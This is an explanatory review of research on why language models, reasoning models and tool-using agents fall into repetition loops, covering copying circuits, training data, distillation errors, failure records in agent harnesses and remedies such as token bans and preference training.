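No single set of parts explains all loops, possibly in part because loops begin in different ways. Mahaut and Franzon tested this with Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, about 82% of 16,000 openings from ordinary text led to repetition. As described earlier, prompts that already contained two copies of a passage led to the same repeated text, but the model's confidence developed differently.

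The attention heads behaved differently too. When the prompt supplied the copies, a few heads did most of the copying, and the model's confidence rose sharply at about the second copy, much as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. These heads became more specialised during training. With ordinary openings, the repetition appeared early in training and had no clear circuit behind it. Activity was spread over many heads from early on, and the model paid disproportionate attention to tokens that carry little information. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model falls back on this kind of repetition when it cannot find anything relevant in its context.

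The loops also responded differently to top-p sampling, where a higher threshold allows less probable tokens. When the prompt contained several copies of a passage, the model mostly stayed in the same loop even at high thresholds. One prompt that repeated an advertisement for a film download produced the same output at thresholds of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. After ordinary openings, the model often still repeated itself at high thresholds, but it repeated a different passage.

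The two processes are not always so distinct. The much smaller Pythia-70m relied on the same two heads in both conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, the differences shrank as copies accumulated, so a loop may start as a fallback and continue as copying. This would help explain why disabling repetition neurons stops only some loops, since disabling them targets the stage after copies exist.

If a transcript can't distinguish these two processes, it is even less likely to reveal whether an agent's repeated action reflects a preference.

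### Does the fault lie in the training text or the network?

Researchers also disagree about where the tendency comes from. In 2021, Zihao Fu and colleagues attributed it to language itself, particularly to "high-inflow" words. A word has high inflow if its probabilities of following each possible preceding word add up to a large total. Generated text keeps returning to such words, and each return is another chance to repeat what followed them before.

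Li and colleagues blame repetition in the training text more generally. They split each of five datasets into six equal parts by how repetitive the texts were, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. Newer models showed the same pattern. After fine-tuning on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, 15% of the two-word sequences in Llama 2's output were repeats, compared with 54% after fine-tuning on more repetitive material based on Wikipedia. Other differences between the two sets could account for some of the gap.

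The main experiment used the full datasets but randomly hid repeated word sequences from the model's attention during training. On Wikipedia text, this reduced repeated two-word sequences in the output from 47.1% to 9.8%. Hiding the same number of random words only reduced them to 38.3%, so it mattered that the hidden words were repeats. But hiding repeats also made the model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3, presumably in part because it learned to rely less on legitimate repetition.

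However, hiding repeats from attention also deprives the network of practice at copying, so those who blame copying circuits would predict the same improvement. It is also unclear whether earlier remedies work only by penalizing repetition, as Li and colleagues argue. One of these, ScaleGrad, penalizes all words that have already appeared, and it cut repeated pairs from 47.1% to 12.5%. Restricting the penalty to repeated word sequences gave 17.5%, but restricting it to an equally large random selection still gave 23.0%, about 70% of the full benefit.

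The two explanations are largely compatible, since a network could learn to copy from repetitive text and then copy too much. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), repetition during training made a small model learn sooner to look up items from its context. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), researchers added repeated passages to ordinary training text to improve a model's recall. Yan and colleagues also think that training a model to predict text well inevitably leads it to reinforce repeated tokens. Researchers still disagree about whether the training text alone determines how badly a model loops.

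Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models to find out. He gave each one a random pair of tokens, took the most probable next token, and kept going, always showing the model only the last two tokens. He did this from 96 starting pairs and counted how often the model ended up repeating a single token forever. These four models are of similar size and all trained on the same collection of text, the Pile:

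| Model | Parameters | Starts that ended in one repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5.2% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% |

The training text and the number of parameters therefore do not determine the outcome on this measure. The basic design does not explain it either, because Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, while RWKV and Mamba are not. The gap between Pythia and GPT-Neo also persisted in larger versions. In a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, 59% of the starts led to the same token, a line break, but the model almost never stayed there. Pythia models usually did. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text may determine where a model ends up, and that something in the network may determine whether it gets stuck.

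The census is also evidence against Fu and colleagues' explanation. The tokens where models ended up had high inflow, but so do most common words. In only one of 13 models did these tokens have unusually high inflow compared with the 50 tokens closest to them in frequency.

As Vera Zúñiga says, a comparison of finished models can't refute an experiment like Li and colleagues', which changed the training and measured the result. Pythia and GPT-Neo may also differ in their optimizers, the order of their training text, and other factors he could not control. He did compare Pythia with a version trained on text with most duplicates removed, and found little change (45.8% against 42.7%). But the second model was trained on almost one and a half passes through its smaller collection, which brought some of the repetition back.

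The measure is also far removed from ordinary use. When he gave six models the last 16 tokens instead of the last two, four of them never ended in a loop of one repeated token. The census counts only single-token loops, so it can't distinguish a model stuck on a longer passage, like the 14-token sentence about the lunar crater, from one that isn't stuck.

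## Why do reasoning models loop, and what repeats first, the ideas or the words?

Reasoning models write out long reasoning, which gives them many chances to get stuck. They also go back over earlier work by rechecking a result, restating the problem or starting again. A model that keeps doing this is going in circles even if it words each round differently. A loop may therefore begin when the model stops making progress, before there is any repeated text to copy.

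### How often reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. The rule is strict because solutions to math problems reuse expressions. Nearly all the extra responses flagged by a looser rule (10 tokens, 10 times) were false alarms.

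All nine models looped less as the temperature rose. These are the rates for two groups of models at temperature 0:

| Model | Parameters | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 32 billion | 4% |

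Developers made the OpenThinker3 models by distillation, training a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher". A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. Loops are also more common on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

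Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, looping more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated remarks like "We'll produce answer in plain text." These loops began after the model had solved the problem, so not every loop in a reasoning model begins with a failure to make progress.

### An easy move and a hard one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which errors in learning could lead to loops. The first applies when the right next step is hard to learn but a step backwards is easy. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher moves on 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Restating a fact is easier to learn because it is much the same in every problem, while the right way to move on depends on the details.

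Their Proposition 3.1 works out what a student learns if it can't tell those details apart. There are $n$ equally common situations, each with its own right move. The teacher makes the right move with probability $1-p$ and the easy move with probability $p$. Because the student can't distinguish the situations, it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Let $q_0$ be its probability for the easy move and $q_i$ its probability for the right move in situation $i$. Its average training loss is then

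$$-p\log q_0 \;-\; \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The weights $p$ and $(1-p)/n$ (counted $n$ times) add up to 1, and a loss of this form is lowest when each probability equals its weight. So the best the student can do is to set $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$, this gives:

| Moves the student can't tell apart | Easy move | Each hard move | Greedy decoding picks |
|---|---|---|---|
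| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | the right move |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | one of the hard moves |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | the easy move |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | the easy move |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | the easy move |

The student has correctly learned to move on 70% of the time. But when $n \geq 3$, each way of moving on is less probable than the easy move, so greedy decoding always picks the easy move. If that move leads back to the same point, the model loops.

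Temperature changes how often this happens. With $n = 5$, the easy move has a probability of 90% at temperature 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1.0. Even at 1.0, the student picks the right move only 14% of the time, compared with the teacher's 70%. This may help explain why the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher at temperatures where they hardly looped.

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer to find its way through a star-shaped graph. The start point leads to a hub with five outgoing paths, one of which ends at the goal. Each training example listed the graph's connections in scrambled order, followed by a walk that at each step moved one point closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise jumped back to the start. Only the choice at the hub is hard, since every later point has just one way forward.

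With greedy decoding, the trained model often shuttled between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, when picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter paths, the model could learn the right turn, and the loops all but disappeared. In another version, the training walks sometimes tried a wrong path. A model trained on these succeeded in 72% of tests at temperature 1.0, but its walks averaged 67 tokens, against 25 for a perfect learner. (These figures come from models that the researchers retrained after a reader spotted a technical error, which changed some results but not the main conclusions.)

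### Why this is not a taste for safety

Pipis and colleagues call this first mechanism "risk aversion", a term that could easily mislead. In economics, a risk-averse agent accepts a sure payment over a gamble that pays more on average. The student model's probabilities follow from how often each move appears in the training text and which situations the model can tell apart, not from payoffs, so they would be the same if the easy move were the dangerous one.

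The outcome also depends on how the moves are written down. Suppose the training walks had included a token meaning "go on" before each step forward. The student would give "go on" a probability of 0.7 and the jump back 0.3, so greedy decoding would choose "go on" and then guess among the five paths. The risk of a wrong turn would be the same as before, but the model would now take that risk every time. An agent that really preferred safety wouldn't change its behaviour because the notation changed.

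Something like this mechanism seems to occur in real models. One AIME problem pairs up twelve letters to form two-letter words, each in alphabetical order. With greedy decoding, the smaller OpenThinker3 model (the student) got stuck explaining that the letters of each word are in order. The researchers cut the response off just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue from there, five times each. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 judged whether these contained any of the insights needed for the solution. It found at least one insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in 1 of the student's.

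This fits the account, but it doesn't show that the student's probability was spread thinly over many ways of moving on. To check that, someone would have to list the possible next steps and measure the probability of each, which is hard because the same step can be worded in many ways.

### Making the same mistake again

The second mechanism does not require a hard choice. In another version of the star-graph task, the training walks took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start only after reaching a wrong end. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20%. The trained model came close, but its small errors tended to favour the same paths on each visit to the start. Its top-ranked path was the same as on the previous visit 80% of the time.

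Greedy decoding turns such a small lead into a fixed choice. The model took its most-used path about 12 times per walk on average and found the goal in only 44% of tests. At every temperature tested above zero, it succeeded about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1.0 its walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Randomness works well here because the errors are so small.

These loops aren't repetition loops in the strict sense, because earlier copies of the output don't make later ones more likely. The second-ranked path stayed the same 60% of the time, although greedy decoding never chose it and so left no record of it in the context to copy. The probability of the most-used path stayed at about 21% however often the model had taken it, whereas the self-reinforcement effect would have raised it.

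When the training walks were slightly less likely to repeat a path, the model never repeated one under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

A similar pattern appeared when the smaller OpenThinker3 model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It left the last digit out of a sum, reached a contradiction, went back, and made the same mistake several more times. When the teacher continued from the first contradiction, it found the error in all five greedy attempts. At temperature 0.7, the teacher recovered in all 50 attempts and the student in 19 of 50. That gap is much larger than the small errors in the star-graph task, so the difficulty of the right step probably contributed too.

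### Ideas first, then words

In both AIME examples, the model repeated ideas before it repeated sentences. It explained the order of the letters in many different ways before settling on a few fixed phrases. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the internal activity of two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B.

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to provoke loops. Three of its seven task types require long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require keeping track of many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about who is lying. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

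For statement loops, they averaged the model's last-layer activity over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups with similar activity. Some time before the text began to repeat, the model was already cycling through the same few groups in varying words. One group in Qwen3-8B included "This is getting too complicated" and "Wait, let me re-read the problem statement once more." Words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually common just before a loop, which suggests that the model keeps retrying without making progress.

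Duan and colleagues illustrate this order with individual responses but do not report how often it holds. They also trained a monitor on the same kind of internal activity. When it correctly predicted a loop, it did so about 36 to 51 sentences ahead on average, depending on the model. But it also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of responses that never looped. In some of these, the model may have repeated the same ideas for a while and then recovered.

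The start of word-for-word repetition is more abrupt. Duan and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats, but if one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.06. Entropy fluctuated during normal reasoning but fell sharply towards zero when the text began to repeat. The model's internal activity also became almost identical from one repetition to the next. Pipis and colleagues describe a more gradual change, with probabilities that look fairly normal at first and become more extreme as the loop goes on. The two groups may have marked the start of the loop at different points.

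According to Duan and colleagues, numerical loops usually begin when a calculation produces a long run of the same digits, which fills the recent context and makes more of them likely. The model may not have been repeating ideas beforehand. The ideas therefore seem to repeat first in many statement loops, while numerical loops can start with the repeated text itself.

### Do larger models loop less?

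Duan and colleagues found "no significant correlation" between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. These are some of their LoopBench results, at temperature 0.6 for the open models and with default settings for Gemini and Claude:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
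| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Training matters a great deal, since the two groups of Qwen models differ far more from each other than the models within each group differ from one another. Comparing models from many developers can therefore hide the effect of size. Within each group, statement loops were less common in larger models. Qwen3's overall loop total stayed flat only because numerical loops increased.

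Some of those numerical loops may not be faults. LoopBench counts a numerical loop when repeated digits take up more than 500 tokens, because it assumes no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of its published examples asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that wrote it with one digit per token would be marked as looping. If larger models are more likely to write out such answers in full, this could help explain why their numerical loops increased, though Duan and colleagues did not test that.

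The settings also differed. Duan and colleagues applied a mild repetition penalty to all open models, while Pipis and colleagues used none. The penalty may have prevented some loops in smaller models.

Newer evidence mostly supports the idea that larger models loop less. *Jais 3* (2026) reports on six open models for Arabic and English, all trained by the same team with much the same method. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, looped in 31.1% of responses across three fairly low temperatures, and the largest, with 375 billion, looped in 5.4%. The rate didn't fall with every increase in size. A 36-billion-parameter model that uses only about 4 billion parameters for each token looped in 9.9% of responses, compared with 6.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters.

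Larger models also seem to repeat ideas less often. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examines failed attempts at AIME problems and counts a loop whenever the model repeatedly resumes from a step it has already found to be wrong. A substantial share of the failed attempts contained such loops, but larger models had fewer of them.

### How copying holds a loop in place

A loop that begins as a repeated failure to make progress fills the context with similar text, and the model can then keep looping by copying that text. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first version of their star-graph task. Normally, the probability of jumping back to the start stayed roughly constant, however long the loop had lasted. They then replaced one in every thousand training walks with one that only moved back and forth between the start and the hub. In the version with exploration, the probability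 of jumping back then rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Even a little repetitive training text can apparently teach a model to continue a loop.

Repeated text can also trap a model that would have avoided the loop by itself. In the problem about divisibility by 22, the student got past its contradiction but then got stuck again, listing the same sums over and over. The teacher had solved the problem when it took over earlier, but when it took over at this point, it continued the loop in all five greedy attempts. With sampling at temperature 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 attempts made progress, compared with 10 of the student's.

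Changing the context can break a loop. Duan and colleagues interrupted numerical loops by inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer. Even under greedy decoding, 58% to 80% of the responses then finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. The models could therefore leave the loop, but this result doesn't show whether their answers were right.

Another approach is to train the model to avoid the first repeated token. The Jais team let each model generate loops and found the token where it began to copy itself. They then trained the model to give that token a lower score than other plausible tokens at the same point, while keeping the remaining scores nearly unchanged. This method, final token preference optimization, cut the average loop rate across the six models from 13.8% to 1.2%. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the models looped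 in 0.2% to 1.1% of responses. The training also removed most of the effect of temperature. The 7-billion-parameter model had looped in 18.8% of responses at temperature 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6, but afterwards its rate was below 2% at both.

A model that loops less may still be repeating the same ideas. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on 400 prompts. The original model looped on 181 of them, and the retrained model looped on none. But on 113 of those 181 prompts, the retrained model still wrote until it reached the token limit. Some of these responses may have been making slow progress, while others may have been repeating the same ideas in new words, as the edited Gemma 4 models did when they kept correcting themselves.

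## When an agent repeats a failed action, is it copying or choosing?

An agent often gets an outside sign that it has gone wrong, while a model stuck in a mathematical derivation usually doesn't. Suppose an agent tries to look up the appointments for one day and writes the date as "September 19, 2026", but the calendar tool accepts only 2026-09-19 and returns an error. If the agent makes the same call again, it may be copying the first call, which the harness has just added to its context. It may instead have judged that the call is still its best move. Or whatever produced the call the first time may have produced it again.

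Gumaan has made the most careful attempt so far to measure the part played by copying, though only in very small models.

### Measuring what a failure record does

Let $C$ be the context before the attempt, $a$ the failed call and $o$ the error message, both of which most harnesses then add to the context. Gumaan defines the *corrective gain* as the drop in the log-probability of the failed call once the harness has recorded the failure:

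$$G = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C, a, o)$$

The gain is positive if the record made the call less likely, as harness designers intend, and negative if it made the call more likely.

To separate the two things that the record adds, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded", which gives no hint of success or failure. If $o_0$ is the neutral message, the total change splits into two parts:

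$$-G = \big[\log p(a \mid C, a, o_0) - \log p(a \mid C)\big] + \big[\log p(a \mid C, a, o) - \log p(a \mid C, a, o_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of having the call's exact tokens in the context. The second is the effect of the report that the call failed. If an agent picked calls for their likely results, the second bracket should be clearly negative. The first should not be large and positive, because an agent rarely has a reason to repeat a call that the system has just recorded.

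The experiment used six models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for things like files, contacts and messages. Gumaan made each failed call by breaking a correct one in a set way, such as misspelling the tool's name or leaving out an argument, so that every model faced the same mistakes. Gumaan also tested three of the models on program repair, where the failed action was a short Python program with one error, such as a reversed comparison, and the error message was the real output of the Python interpreter.

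In the office, the gain was negative for all six models. Recording the failure raised the log-probability of the failed call by 17.4 nats on average, or about one nat per token. For every model, this increase appeared in at least 90% of the individual mistakes. The increase was larger in program repair (73.6 nats) because programs are much longer than tool calls, but it was still roughly one nat per token.

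In the office, the call's surface form accounted for 14.5 nats, or 83% of the effect. The error message added almost 3 nats more, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the interpreter's output did lower the probability of the faulty program a little, so the models were at least slightly sensitive to error messages. But having the program in the context typically had an effect about 60 times as large.

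A rise of 17.4 nats multiplies a probability by about 35 million. This sounds more dramatic than it is, because any particular string of that length starts out extremely improbable. Gumaan therefore reports two other measures. The repeat probability compares the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, and gives the failed call's share of their combined probability. The exact repeat rate is the share of cases in which greedy decoding would write the failed call again, token for token. On average, the repeat probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 and the exact repeat rate from 0% to 19%, but the models differed widely:

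| Model | Parameters | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Exact repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1.2 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

Nearly all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 model family. In two of the other models, the record made the failed call much more likely but never made it the top choice from start to finish.

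The mistakes weren't the models' own, and the starting rate of 0% means that no model would have written any of them under greedy decoding. A failed call in the context can therefore lead a model to write a mistake it would otherwise have avoided, which is strong evidence of copying. But an agent in ordinary use repeats mistakes it was already inclined to make, and copying may matter less there.

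### Is it the string or the situation?

A failed call in the context gives the model text to copy, but it might also make any mistake more likely by showing that something has gone wrong. To check this, Gumaan put a different failed call in the context and measured the log-probability of the original wrong call, in the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 and in Qwen2.5. The log-probability was 13.7 nats lower than when the context contained the original call, so most of the effect depends on the particular string. This probably understates the role of the string, because the two wrong calls were variants of the same correct call and shared most of their tokens.

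For the same two models, an error message that named the correct argument had no measurable effect compared with the standard one, but more copies of the failed call raised the call's log-probability. Quoting the call in the error message added another 0.7 nats. A second identical failure added 3.3 nats to the effect of the first, and a third added only 0.7 more. This resembles the self-reinforcement effect in ordinary text, which also levels off as copies accumulate.

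Copying also makes the correct call more likely, because it often differs from the failed call by a single name or value. The correct call's log-probability rose by 4.3 nats on average, but the failed call's rose about four times as much.

### Which remedies work

If the string of the failed call causes the repetition, a harness should be able to prevent it by keeping that string out of the context. Gumaan replaced the failed call with a short description generated by the harness, such as "attempt 1 failed: an argument was badly formatted". This removed 76% of the effect and cut exact repeats to 2% or less in every model. In the two models used for the other checks, simply noting that the attempt had failed worked slightly better than the description, so the benefit comes from leaving out the call rather than from explaining the error. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable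 difference.

Those tests measured only the next action. Gumaan also let Qwen2.5, the model with half a billion parameters, work freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. This time the mistakes were its own:

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
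| Keeps both, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps both and bans the failed string | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Describes the failure and bans the string | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

When the agent is one token away from completing a string that has already failed, the ban blocks that token. It leaves the earlier tokens available because the corrected call often begins the same way. Of the remedies, the ban most clearly reduced repetition. The description also seemed to help, and repeats fell slightly with the instruction, but with so few tasks both differences could be due to chance. The instruction raised the number of tasks solved, for unclear reasons, while none of the remedies aimed at the string did. Many of the errors in such a small model are unrelated to loops. For example,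 in 18% of its actions it wrote a sentence where the harness required a tool call.

Deleting the failed attempt was by far the worst option, making exact repeats 2.6 times as common. Deletion returns the context to what it was before the attempt, and greedy decoding always produces the same action from the same context. The 80% rate is close to the highest possible, because if an agent makes the same failing call five times in a row, only the last four count as repeats. Random sampling would make deletion less harmful because the agent could sometimes write a different call. Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, and that the change shouldn't consist of the failed action.

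This result also qualifies the paper's title, *Feedback That Backfires*. Keeping the failed call and the error message led to far fewer repeats than deleting both, 31% against 80%. So for mistakes the model makes by itself, the usual record does help, but less than it could, because it also supplies the string for the model to copy.

It can be hard to tell copying from a mistake that recurs for other reasons. In one task, the agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the answer in a file. It got the number right but wrote the save command in a form the harness could not read, then wrote the same command four more times. It did this whether the harness kept the failed command in the context, deleted it, or replaced it with a description, so it did not need the earlier text to repeat the mistake. With the ban in place, the agent wrote the same faulty command and added pieces of the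 error message to the end, so it apparently still copied from the context, but from the error message rather than the earlier command.

### Would larger models do the same?

Gumaan tested only models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, because the study ran on one laptop. Among the three SmolLM2 models, the effect shrank with size, from 1.2 nats per token in the smallest to 0.7 in the largest. The decrease came from weaker copying, not from better use of error messages.

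A straight line fitted to the six models, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan gives this figure only to argue against relying on it. The crossing point lies far beyond the range of the data, and leaving out one model at a time moves it anywhere from 20 to 79 billion parameters. The direction of the trend may also depend on the kind of text, since Yan and colleagues found that larger models reinforced repeated tokens more strongly when the surrounding words were random.

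Studies of larger or longer-running agents have not used this measure. They contain other evidence about why agents repeat failed actions, and in much of it the repetition doesn't look like copying.

### Predictable long before the loop

Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, studied agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. They used the token probabilities to calculate the entropy of each action, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one option for each token. Tens to hundreds of turns before an agent started repeating itself, the entropy of its recent actions began to drop below the normal range for runs that did not loop.

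A slow decline in entropy could occur because copying built up over time, with each similar command providing more text to copy, or because the agent was running out of untried ideas. Entropy can't be used to distinguish these explanations because it measures only how certain the model is of its next action, not why. *Circular Reasoning*, discussed earlier, reported a much more sudden fall in entropy when reasoning models began to repeat text word for word. Loops in terminal agents may therefore build up more slowly, although the two studies measured entropy over different units.

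Duan, Shieh and colleagues tried two ways to intervene. One adjusts the temperature to make the agent's actions more varied, and the other summarizes the agent's history. Both had modest effects on the share of runs that looped:

| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Replacing old commands with a summary left the smaller model's loop rate above 90% of its original level and the larger model's at about 70%. If the agents had been looping mainly because they copied those commands, the rates should have fallen further. However, a summary can also cause loops by leaving out what the agent has already done. The summaries could therefore have prevented more copying than the overall drop reflects, because new loops of this other kind would have partly offset the reduction.

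### When the record prevents repetition

Chen and colleagues studied cases where an agent repeated a successful call and got the same result. As noted earlier, Qwen3-8B repeats itself far more when the latest call is missing from its context, which is evidence against copying. Some of their further tests examine the cause more directly.

They took 150 points where the agent had looped, rewrote the record of the repeated call in several ways while keeping the context the same length, and sampled 16 next actions from each version. The agent repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the action and its result, and 43.3% with no record. So describing the call instead of showing it verbatim didn't reduce repetition in this model, whereas it removed most of the problem in Gumaan's small models. The comparison is imperfect because a statement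 that identifies a call is likely to reuse some of its text.

A second test mentioned the call in the context without running it. Chen and colleagues went back to just before the agent first made the call, a point from which it made the call in 73.7% of samples. When they added a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it, the rate was 73.9%, so mentioning the call had practically no effect. When the note also gave the result the call would return, the rate fell to 29.0%. The model apparently responded to the information in the note, since an agent that already has the result has less need of the call.

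The model also distinguished pointless repeats from sensible retries, at least to some extent. With the full record, it repeated the call in 51.7% of samples at points where the same call had earlier returned a different result, making another check reasonable. It did so in 16.5% of samples at the points where it had looped.

These results are compatible with Gumaan's. Qwen3-8B has almost five times as many parameters as the largest model in that study. The agent also already favoured the calls in question, which left less room for copying to make them more likely. And a call that succeeded may be easier to treat as finished than one that failed.

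The agent still loops in 29% of runs with its full history. If copying isn't the main cause, part of the reason may be that the record of a call loses influence over time. The agent repeated a call in 4.9% of samples taken immediately after running it, but in 16.5% of samples taken at the point where it had actually looped, with more history in between.

Keeping better records of past actions doesn't stop an agent from looping. Chen and colleagues tried summaries that listed every call the agent had executed and summaries that kept a ledger of the actions it had tried. The agent looped in 52.0% of runs with the list, 62.7% with the ledger, and 57.3% with ordinary summaries. They also tried software that refused to run a repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent still proposed repeated calls in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the software (69.8%).

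The usual remedies for repetition loops did not help either. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased the share of runs with a loop from 57.3% to 63.3%, and a repetition penalty increased it to 65.7%. Both settings made the runs longer, giving the agent more chances to repeat something. Even so, loops that depended on copied tokens should have become less common.

The probabilities at these points also look different from those in a repetition loop, where the next copy is almost certain once the loop has been going for a while. At 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, Chen and colleagues compared the repeated action with the one that later got the agent out. The model gave the better action a higher probability at 49.6% of them, so it favored neither action much overall. These agents don't seem to be locked into repeating themselves, and it would also be a stretch to say that they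 prefer to.

Chen and colleagues reduced the loops by training Qwen3-8B to favour the action that ended a loop over the one that continued it. The trained model looped in 6.1% of runs, but it solved only slightly more tasks than before (25.9%, up from 25.1%). Much of the change came from the agent giving its final answer sooner. Larger models benefited more. Qwen3-32B went from solving 37.7% of tasks to 44.8%.

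### Do loops disappear with size?

*TIDE* (2026) compares 17 models on five text-based tasks. It treats an agent's history as a path through the states of its environment, and it counts a loop when the agent leaves a state, returns to it, and then immediately goes round again by the same actions. An action that changes nothing counts as a round trip of one step. The loop ratio is the share of all actions spent on these repeated rounds. The table gives it for three of the tasks, which are Sudoku, shopping on a simulated website, and FrozenLake, where the agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes:

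| Model | FrozenLake | Sudoku | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 9.5% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

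In most of the comparisons in *TIDE*, larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. *TIDE* describes this pattern as consistent, but the larger Qwen3 and Llama models both looped more than the smaller ones on FrozenLake. The largest models hardly looped at all on most tasks.

This fits Gumaan's finding that copying weakens with size, but the result would be much the same if copying played no part. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and finishes sooner, so it has fewer failed actions to repeat. *TIDE* also reports lower entropy during loops and attributes most loops to overconfidence. As with the terminal agents, low entropy is compatible with either explanation, since a model can assign high probability to its next action because it is copying or because everything in its context points to that action.

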